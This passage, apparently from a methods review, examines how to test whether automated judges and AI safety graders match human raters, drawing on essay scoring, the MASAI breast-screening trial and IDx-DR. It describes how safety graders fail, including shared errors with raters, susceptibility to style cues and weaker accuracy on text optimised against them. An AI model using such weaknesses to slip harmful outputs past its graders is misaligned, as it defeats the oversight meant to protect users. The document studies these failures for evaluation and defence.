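A model can pass the test with all the raters pooled without agreeing with every kind of rater. In simulations with two groups of people who held different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the groups were very unequal in size. Omar and colleagues therefore repeated the test on DICES-350 within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group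 and two others.

The failures are weak evidence of misalignment with a particular group, which is how Omar and colleagues interpret them. All of them were narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that a judge is worse. Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25, so their margin was the tightest. Even a good judge with a 95% chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass them all only about half the time, if the results were independent. The results are still a good reason to collect more labels from the groups where the models failed.

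### Errors that the judge and the raters share

None of the three tests can detect a mistake that the judge and nearly all the raters make. If neither the judge nor ordinary raters recognize a coded threat, they all label the message harmless, and their agreement counts in the judge's favour. A judge that recognized the threat would score worse on that item.

Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem, in which people and the judge both tended towards the same wrong label when they made mistakes. Less accurate judges still passed only 2% of the time. But the simulated people made their mistakes on different items, so the majority was usually right. The simulation doesn't cover items that almost everyone gets wrong.

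Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the best possible judge by their measure always gives the majority label. That judge therefore misses any harmful output that the majority misses. For researchers who have one trusted expert, they offer a version of the test that compares both the judge and the ordinary raters with the expert's labels. This version can expose errors that the judge and the raters share, if the expert catches them. But the judge only has to match the expert about as well as the ordinary raters do, so recruiting weak raters makes the test easier to pass.

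## Acceptance rules for machine scoring of essays and medical images

An automated judge that makes the same mistakes as its raters can pass any test that compares it only with those raters. Testing companies and medical researchers have also had to decide when a machine can stand in for a trained person, and they have used different rules. Companies that score essays check how closely the machine's scores match human ones. Researchers in a Swedish trial of breast screening counted the cancers diagnosed later. The company developing a test for diabetic eye disease set minimum rates of correct results in advance, with advice from the FDA.

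### Essay scores that match human scores

Current practice in large testing programs relies heavily on guidelines by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who wrote them for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the three numerical limits:

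1. The weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
2. It is less than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters.
3. The standardised mean difference between machine and human scores is less than 0.15.

Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger errors. The usual version squares them, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scores / mean squared difference expected by chance)

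The chance figure is the mean squared difference you would get by pairing each machine score with the human score of a randomly chosen essay. If it is 2 and the real pairs give 0.5, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. With only two possible scores, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

The second limit applies to the drop in agreement, often called degradation:

degradation = weighted kappa (human, human) − weighted kappa (machine, human)

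If two human raters agree with a weighted kappa of 0.82, and the machine agrees with a human rater with a weighted kappa of 0.75, the drop is 0.07 and the machine passes.

The third limit catches a machine that is too generous or too harsh on average:

standardised mean difference = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of human scores

Casabianca and colleagues studied a task from an English test in which pupils described a picture and could score 0, 1 or 2. The human scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, so the limit is 0.09 points. A machine could give about one pupil in eleven an extra point without exceeding it.

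A rule based on weighted kappa alone would allow much larger shifts. When Casabianca and colleagues raised the machine's scores on this task by about half a standard deviation, weighted kappa was still 0.78. The test helps determine which pupils need English language support. On a shortened version, in which this task supplied 8.7% of the points, the raised scores put about 8% of pupils at a different performance level than human scoring did, compared with about 1% for the machine's original scores.

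An average over all students can also hide unfairness to some of them. Suppose the machine scores a fifth of students 0.3 standard deviations too low and everyone else correctly. The overall difference is 0.06 standard deviations, well within the limit. Williamson, Xi and Breyer therefore count the consequences for subgroups as part of the evidence for using a machine. The rest of the evidence is the machine's agreement with human raters, its fit with the test's purpose, how its scores relate to independent measures, and how well it works on other tasks.

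### What a cut-off of 0.70 allows

The reasoning behind the 0.70 threshold is that its square is 0.49, so the machine accounts for about half of the variance in human scores. The threshold is a round number with no direct link to how many students get the wrong result.

A fixed cut-off also ignores how reliable the human raters are. Researchers define a response's true score as the average it would get from an unlimited number of raters, and estimate the machine's correlation with it like this:

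correlation (machine, true score) = correlation (machine, human) / √correlation (human, human)

If two people's scores correlate at 0.45, even a machine that always gave the true score would correlate at √0.45, or 0.67, with one person's scores, and so would fail a cut-off of 0.70. A machine that correlates at 0.70 would pass even where two people correlate at 0.95, although it is far worse than either of them.

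The limit on the drop deals with the second case, because it would require the machine's agreement to exceed 0.85. The two limits coincide when human agreement is 0.80. The limit on the drop is stricter when human agreement is higher than that, and the minimum of 0.70 is stricter when it is lower. The combination is useful because the minimum stops a random judge from passing when people barely agree, whereas AltRA-Test can let one pass.

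A drop of 0.10 in correlation is still quite large. If two people's scores correlate at 0.80, one person's scores account for 80% of the variance in true scores. If a machine's scores correlate with a person's at 0.70, the machine's scores account for only 61% (0.49 / 0.80).

Casabianca and colleagues examine a measure that removes random human error, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

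PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores / variance of true scores)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a machine that gives everyone the average true score. One reported item had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both well within acceptable limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a weighted kappa of 0.86 on the same scores should imply a PRMSE above 0.4. They may come from different samples, since estimating PRMSE requires responses with at least two human ratings.

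PRMSE has no accepted cut-off either. In the picture task, the altered scores that moved 8% of pupils to a different level had a PRMSE of 0.66, but another set with a PRMSE of 0.68 moved only about 1%. Averaging over raters removes only the errors that differ between them, so if nearly all raters give long essays too much credit, the true scores of those essays will be too high.

The limits also apply to observed figures and make no allowance for sampling error. In Casabianca and colleagues' data, 568 of 11,532 pupils had two human scores on the picture task, and those scores had a correlation of 0.82. The 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.85, which is more than half as wide as the permitted drop. The Australian National Assessment Program's report *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* calls a machine's scores "equivalent" to human ones based on kappas, correlations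 and rates of matching scores, none of which is an equivalence test.

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues more broadly that agreement statistics can't show how much rater error there is or what kind. The usual thresholds may therefore allow too much error, especially in tests with many written answers.

### What testing programs do now

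Testing programs still use these statistics, but some also have people score answers after the machine has passed. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.7 million written answers in its reading and language arts tests. An automated engine scored the answers, and people independently scored about 28% of them. When an answer had a human score, that score became final.

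People scored a random sample of about 10% of answers to check the engine. They also scored answers that the engine had marked as unusual or scored with the least confidence. The state's contractors retrained the engine on the random sample during the testing period, holding back about 15% of the sample to measure performance. They reported exact agreement, weighted kappa and the standardised mean difference, including separate results for groups of students. Every item met the state's criteria.

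The engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that Texas was sending the right answers to people. The random sample also lets the state notice if the engine gets worse, which a single validation study can't do. But about seven million answers received only a machine score, and the random check still uses human scores as the standard.

Testing companies try to make that standard a good one. The testing company ETS recommends that raters first pass a qualifying test, made up of responses whose scores several experts have agreed on. Supervisors can then mix more of these responses into a rater's work to see whether accuracy is slipping. These checks give some protection against teaching a machine the habits of careless raters. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, also consider the quality of the human scores when they evaluate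 a scoring system, along with the system's purpose and the design of the test.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Some cancers missed in breast screening later cause symptoms, which reveals mistakes that no reader noticed. The Swedish MASAI trial used these cancers to test whether AI could take over part of the radiologists' work.

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk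 images. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive.

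The trial tested non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, so it had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate with ordinary screening. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), justifies the margin only by the "interplay of number of interval cancers and workload". At the rate the trial found with ordinary screening, a 20% increase is about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. That may be acceptable in return for nearly halving the radiologists' reading, but the registration doesn't explain why the margin was 20% rather than, say, 30%.

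A relative margin avoids the problem in the ximelagatran trial, where a fixed margin became far too generous because patients had few strokes. But the registration doesn't relate the margin to the benefit of having a second radiologist, which would be the equivalent of M1. If dropping the second reader for most women, without any AI, raised interval cancers by 15%, a large enough trial could pass software that contributed nothing. MASAI had no group with a single reader and no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of dropping the second reader.

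Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report the final result:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases".

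The trial passed narrowly: the AI group needed at least 11% fewer interval cancers than the ordinary screening group, and it had 12% fewer. With about 175 interval cancers in total, the upper end of the confidence interval is roughly 1.35 times the observed ratio, so the trial would have failed if both groups had had the same number, even with more than 100,000 participants.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 338 / (338 + 82). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the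 additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that AI did not lead to more diagnoses of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. These findings suggest early detection, the more hopeful explanation, but two years isn't long enough to be sure.

The main drawback of this approach is the time it takes. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the final result appeared in January 2026. That result applies to version 1.7.0 of one program. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), adds that the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

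### Minimum accuracy for a diabetic eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but fewer than half of patients get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. The IDx-DR software examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor interpreting the images. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

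Requiring an automated system to match ophthalmologists could have been a low standard. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected an average of 33%, 34% or 73% of cases.

The researchers instead compared IDx-DR with a specialist reading center in Wisconsin. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, where staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. Certified photographers then took better photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded this second set without seeing the software's results, and the majority decided each grade.

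| | Rate to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded its targets. Both estimates did, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below the 85% target. The formal test required the trial only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did. With the same 198 cases, the trial could have ruled out a sensitivity below 85% only if the software had detected about 90% of them.

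The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes 85% and 82.5% as performance thresholds that reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Expected enrollment is a practical reason for a target, but it has no bearing on how many missed cases are acceptable. The severity of the missed cases also matters. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

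Abràmoff and colleagues also checked whether the software passed only because some data were missing. The reading center had no complete grade for 40 people. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but still high enough to rule out 75%. The software could not use the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 173 / 208, or 83%. In practice they need not be missed, because the FDA instructs clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result.

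The value of a minimum standard depends on the accuracy of the reference. A scan that measures the thickness of the retina showed swelling at its center in 19 people. Of the 19, the expert readers had identified only six from photographs, while IDx-DR flagged 16. If the photographs had been the only reference, some of IDx-DR's correct warnings could have counted as false alarms.

An accurate system may still not benefit patients. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence for AI in this field still comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that follow patient outcomes. But accuracy studies are much faster, and Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled all their participants in about seven months. An outside company locked the software before the trial, and the FDA requires a protocol that defines which later changes could significantly affect the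 software's safety or effectiveness.

### Three machines under three rules

The same machine can pass one rule and fail another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a disease, and neither the doctors nor the machine raises any false alarms. The table applies the limits for essay scoring, an outcome trial with MASAI's margin, and a minimum sensitivity of 85%. It assumes that the trial is large enough and that every missed case is eventually found.

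| Doctors detect | Machine detects | Essay-scoring limits | Outcome trial, 20% margin | Minimum sensitivity of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 60 cases | The same 60 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same 60 cases | Those 60 and 30 more | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 95 cases each | 86 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the top row, the machine agrees perfectly with the doctors, but it misses the same 40 cases they do. Patients are no worse off than before. In the middle row, the machine detects 50% more cases than the doctors, but it fails because its kappa with them (0.78) is too far below their kappa with each other (1).

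Replacing a doctor with the machine in the bottom row would raise the number of missed cases from 5 to 14, even though the machine's sensitivity is above the minimum. If it and the doctors miss cases independently, its kappa with a doctor is also high, at 0.89, only 0.05 below the figure for two doctors. A minimum sensitivity can prevent these extra misses only if it is close to what the best available doctors achieve, which has to be measured by testing them against the same reference as the machine.

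## How well current judges and safety graders have been shown to match people

The limits for essay scoring, MASAI's margin and IDx-DR's minimum sensitivity all existed before anyone saw the results they applied to. Published checks of language-model judges rarely include a limit, so readers who want to know whether a judge is close enough to human raters have to choose a margin themselves and work out whether the published figures could meet it.

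Some of these checks compare a judge with a few specialists, and others use a crowd. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* puts each of 450 harmful-looking requests in two contexts, one that makes it safe to answer and one that makes it unsafe. It compares seven models' safety judgments with the majority vote of about 21 crowd workers. The table lists these two and four other checks from 2026, with 95% intervals calculated from the published figures.

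| Study | What the judge decides | Items and people | Result (95% interval) | Margin set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Is a response safe? | 200 responses, two raters | 93% agreement (89% to 96%) | None reported |
| *DailySafe* | Is a conversation safe? | 300 transcripts, manual labels | 89.7% agreement (86% to 93%) | None reported |
| *LongDS-Bench* | Is a data analysis correct? | About 440 answers | 93% agreement (90% to 95%) | None reported |
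| Baig and colleagues | Which proposal is better? | 92 pairs, ten researchers | 60% agreement for the best model (50% to 70%) | None reported |
| Stanford AIMS Lab | Is a request safe in context? | 900 items, about 21 raters each | Matches published item by item | None reported |
| Omar and colleagues | How safe is a chatbot's conversation? | 350 conversations, 123 raters | 4 of 11 models passed | 10% of human disagreement |

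The number of answers for *LongDS-Bench*, about 440, is estimated from its 31 errors at 93% agreement. Only Omar and colleagues tested judges against a margin, and on these data a judge could lose more than half of what a person contributes and still fall within that margin.

### Applying a margin to the published figures

The first three judges in the table agree with people on about nine items in ten. If researchers use such a judge to estimate how often a model does something, they need to test the gap between the rate based on the judge's labels and the rate based on people's labels. The calculations below use a margin of 5 percentage points, chosen only for illustration.

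Kumar and colleagues published enough to run this test. Their grader flagged 100 of 200 responses and people flagged 112, a gap of 6 points with a 90% interval from about 3 to 9, so the grader fails. It would pass with a margin of 10 points, but only because half of the sample consisted of responses it had flagged. On the assumptions used earlier for ordinary use, in which it flags 10% of responses, the result would be:

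gap = 0.90 × 0.13 − 0.10 × 0.01 = 11.6 points

90% interval = 11.6 ± 1.645 × 3.0, or about 7 to 17 points

The grader would now fail with the 10-point margin as well. The whole interval lies beyond the 5-point margin, so on these assumptions the data are good evidence that the grader underreports harm by more than 5 points.

To tell whether the judge in *DailySafe* passes, a reader needs to know how many of its 31 mismatches were missed harms and how many were false alarms, because agreement is 89.7% however they split. If they split 18 to 13, the gap in flag rates would be 1.7 points and its 90% interval would end just below 5 points. If they split 19 to 12, the interval would end just above 5. If all 31 were missed harms, the judge would understate the rate of harm by 10 points.

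*LongDS-Bench* reports that 22 of its judge's errors were too lenient and 9 were too strict. The judge passed about 3 points more answers than people did, with a 90% interval from about 1 to 5 points. This difference is significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.03), and the upper end of the interval is almost exactly at the margin. The judge is probably a little too lenient, by an amount that many users could accept or correct for.

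*CASE-Bench* is large enough for a stricter test. If a judge disagreed with the majority on 16% of the 900 items, the 90% interval for the gap would extend only about 2 points to each side, or slightly more because each request appears twice. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes each judge's result on each item, so other researchers could run the test without collecting new labels. They would have to choose the judge and the method in advance, because the best of the 21 combinations in the dataset will look better than it is. Those combinations come from seven models and three ways of getting a verdict from each, including a direct answer and a score from 1 to 10 with a cut-off at 5.5.

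### Judges that agree almost as well as people do

Other developers compare the judge's agreement with human raters to the agreement between human raters. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* reports 80.0% agreement between human raters and 78.1% between the judge and human raters, a drop of 1.9 points. Whether this result rules out a true drop of 5 points depends on how many episodes people labelled.

With two labels and two people per item, each item contributes one of three values to the drop:

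- 1 if the people agree with each other but not with the judge
- −½ if the people disagree, because the judge must then agree with exactly one of them
- 0 if all three agree

These cases would have to make up about 12%, 20% and 68% of the episodes to produce the published percentages. The standard error of the drop is then about 41 / √n points. With 200 episodes, the upper end of the 90% interval would be near 7 points, and bringing it below 5 would take about 475 episodes. By the same calculation, *EUDAIMONIA*, where the drop was 2.2 points, would need about 360 items if its judge also chose between two labels. Without samples this large, the percentages show only that no large difference was found.

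*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses a weaker argument, that the judge's kappas with experts fall within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The two experts who agree least set the lower end of that range. Labelling fewer items makes every kappa less precise and tends to widen the range, so a judge is more likely to pass in a small study, as it is when passing only requires finding no significant difference.

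### Judging proposals for AI safety research

*TASTE* tests the scoring of research proposals, which is harder than spotting unsafe text. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, and had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

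Most of the resulting preferences were too unreliable to use. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it matched 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each with that one researcher's preference as the correct answer.

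They tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. The best was Anthropic's Fable 5. Its interval is:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 5.1 points

95% interval = 60 ± 1.96 × 5.1, or about 50% to 70%

This rules out a true rate of 77%, the estimate for human researchers, but only just rules out guessing, if at all. Picking the best of many models also makes a lucky score more likely. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would get at least 55 of 92 pairs right about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time.

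The interval is also too narrow, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. On average, each pair shares a proposal with at least five others, so a model that overrates one proposal may get several pairs wrong for the same reason. If results for pairs that share a proposal had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would roughly double and the interval would run from about 46% to 74%. It would still exclude 77%, but it would include the 50% expected from guessing.

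The human figure is also uncertain because Baig and colleagues could check only 85 of the pairs, which gives an interval from about 68% to 86%. The gap between Fable 5 and people is 17 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 30 if the pairs are independent, and from about −2 to 36 with the correlation above. Both intervals include gaps smaller and larger than 10 points, so the data don't show whether Fable 5 is within 10 points of a researcher.

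#### What the 77% measures

The two proposals in a pair answered different questions, so often no two researchers had scored both. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score at random from one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. They then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score, leaving out ties. People use a five-point scale differently, so mixing their scores probably makes agreement look slightly lower than it is. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, according to the summary posted with *TASTE*, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. However, the filters were chosen partly by how much they raised agreement among these same researchers, which may make human agreement look higher than it is.

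In the comments on that post, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other before settling on their scores and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's developers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. This matters to anyone thinking of replacing a single reviewer, because on unfiltered proposals, one researcher working alone predicted another's preference so poorly that a model could do as well by guessing.

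Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Fable 5's overall score implies that it got only about 4 of them right, when guessing would give 9. People and models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models gave the question too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

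The 74 pairs don't show that Fable 5 agrees with the labels as often as people do. Before the ten-pair limit, researchers agreed with the labels on 79% of pairs of this kind, 10 points more than Fable 5. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 23 points, so Fable 5 could still be much worse than people.

A benchmark of this size would struggle to show that even an excellent model was good enough. Suppose a future model and a researcher each matched the labels on 77% of pairs and made their mistakes independently. They would differ in whether they were right on about 35% of pairs. For an 80% chance of showing that the model was no more than 10 points worse, the number of independent pairs needed is:

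n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.354 / 0.10² = about 220

A 5-point margin would require nearly 900. Each label took two people up to an hour, so a benchmark that large would be expensive.

Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Baig and colleagues also tested Opus 5 and Kimi K3, among others, and every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing would usually produce. The lowest score was about 41%, and guessing would be an unlikely explanation for a low score only if a model got 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right (39%).

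### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Validation applies to one version of a judge, and developers replace models every few months. To measure what such a replacement changes, Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, adapted from machine-learning conference submissions in which reviewers had already identified flaws. They fixed the prompts and analysis before each stage. One aim was to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter.

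| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) |
| Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |

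Two of the three judges became more lenient, so newer versions aren't always stricter. Three replacements are too few to say what usually happens.

Gemma's results show why the average score is a poor guide. The change in its average wasn't significant and would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, because the 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.23. Yet anyone using Gemma to select the top 30% of proposals would have replaced about two in five of their selections. Some of that turnover is noise, since the same version gives slightly different scores on each run, but repeated scores agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.86 to 0.93.

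The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments remained specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals. A developer who read a few of its explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same judge could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. Validating it on one task or with one prompt would therefore have given the wrong impression of how it did on another.

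For Qwen and Gemma, the newer version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the older version. The new versions therefore disagree with the old ones partly because they are better, and a team that accepted a new judge only if it matched the old one's scores might reject the better judge. The team could avoid this by keeping its human-labelled items and testing each new version on them, which takes no extra human time.

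Zhang and Yang propose a check that needs about 200 scores from the new judge on such a fixed set. If most scores have collapsed to one value, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the order of items has changed more than it would from rerunning the old judge, the team should score everything again. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores. Adjustment is unlikely to be enough in the other cases, because a single formula applied to all scores corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. The check gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models, although Zhang and Yang settled its thresholds after seeing some of their data. The fixed set also has to resemble the judge's ordinary work. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on a set built to include clear successes and failures, nearly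 three times its shift on ordinary proposals.

### Rating scales and the style of the text

Changing only the numbers on a rating scale can change agreement. Li and colleagues compared three scales and found the best agreement on 0 to 5 and the worst on 0 to 10. People and models could give fractions on every scale, so 0 to 10 allowed no finer distinctions. Each person rated every item on all three scales, in random order, so differences between raters can't explain the result.

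Each model's scores also varied with the rating scale, even after conversion to a common scale. The converted scores nearly matched on toxicity and moral choices, but matched much less closely on the quality of chatbot answers and news summaries. The best scale also differed between tasks. Validating a judge on one scale therefore doesn't validate it on another. Li and colleagues compared the average of twelve people with the average of six models. Averaging removes individual quirks, so one model and one person would usually agree less well. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o, and ran without extended reasoning.

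The style of the graded text can matter as much as the scale. Xu and colleagues made 63,000 altered versions of answers to 4,500 questions without changing what the answers said. Some versions had a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or to the much weaker GPT-2, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. Others had a few added linking phrases or an academic-looking citation. Such changes could influence all seven judges they tested, although many of the changes did not affect the score. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by more than favourable ones raised them. Order also mattered in *TASTE*, where swapping the two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

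These effects can also cause ranking bias, for instance if one chatbot adds citations to its answers and the other doesn't. Checking answers from only one of the chatbots wouldn't reveal this bias. A grader can be less accurate on text that someone has optimised against it, so good agreement on ordinary outputs may not carry over to such text.

Developers may be able to find the affected items without having people label everything. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the internal activity of open models acting as judges, to identify altered answers whose scores would drop by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in its training, the predictor ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. Developers with access to the judge's internal activity could send the highest-ranked answers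 to human raters, much as Texas does with essays that its scoring engine scores with low confidence.

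## Setting a margin for an evaluator that safety depends on

The 5-point margin applied to the published figures was only an illustration. Before a safety grader replaces human reviewers, someone has to decide how many more harmful outputs it may miss than they do. That number depends on how rare the harm is, how much damage a miss could do, and how many harmful outputs the reviewers already miss.

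### Why overall agreement is the wrong quantity

Suppose an AI system produces a million transcripts a month, and 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful. The table compares three graders with the correct labels.

| Grader | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 900 of 1,000 | 999 | 99.89% |
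| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 98.99% |

The grader that never flags anything has the highest agreement. Its kappa is 0, which shows that it is useless, but kappa is also low, at 0.15, for the grader in the bottom row, which catches nine in ten harmful transcripts.

A safety grader needs separate tests for sensitivity and specificity because graders often make one kind of error more than the other, and which kind differs between models. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, compares four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic language model, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20 to 1 with one prompt, and by about 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses. In *Evaluating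 medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges assessed 50 answers to medical questions, and all four were too lenient more often than too strict. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that clinicians had failed and failed one that they had passed.

A judge's miss rate should be calculated over the unsafe responses alone, but it is easy to divide by all responses instead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that a safety judge agreed with experts on 86.7% of 270 responses and had a false negative rate of 9.6%. That rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The published precision implies that about 195 of the responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Its reported false positive rate of 3.7% also becomes about 13% when calculated over the safe responses alone. If unsafe responses had been rare, dividing by all responses would have made almost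 any miss rate look small.

Missing verdicts can also hide misses. Fanar's built-in safety filter often made it refuse to judge a response, especially when the response was a violation. If nobody reads the responses that a grader refuses to judge, a study should count each harmful one as a miss.

### How many extra misses a margin allows

If people miss 10% of the 1,000 harmful transcripts in the example, they miss 100. A grader that just meets a 5-point margin on sensitivity misses 150, which is 50% more. If people miss only 2%, the same margin lets misses rise from 20 to 70. Users encounter only the harm that gets through, so a margin that is a small share of all the harm can still allow a large increase in the harm they encounter.

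A ratio of misses is a clearer way to set the limit. The MASAI trial, for example, set its limit at 1.2 times the usual rate of interval cancers. For a grader, the same limit would allow 120 misses where people make 100, a margin of 2 percentage points if people miss 10%. Whoever sets the limit still has to convert it into a number of events. Twenty extra misses a month may be tolerable if the harm is rude language. If the harm is working instructions for a weapon, probably no margin is defensible, and the grader should be used alongside human review.

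With one margin for all kinds of harm, a grader could miss the worst cases and still pass by catching more of the mild ones. Separate margins prevent this, but each kind of harm then needs its own set of examples.

False alarms are different because they usually take up mainly somebody's time. In the million-transcript example, a drop of one percentage point in specificity adds 9,990 false alarms. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, that is about 500 hours a month, and the company can decide whether to pay for them. If the system blocks flagged outputs automatically, false alarms affect users instead, and the margin should be tighter.

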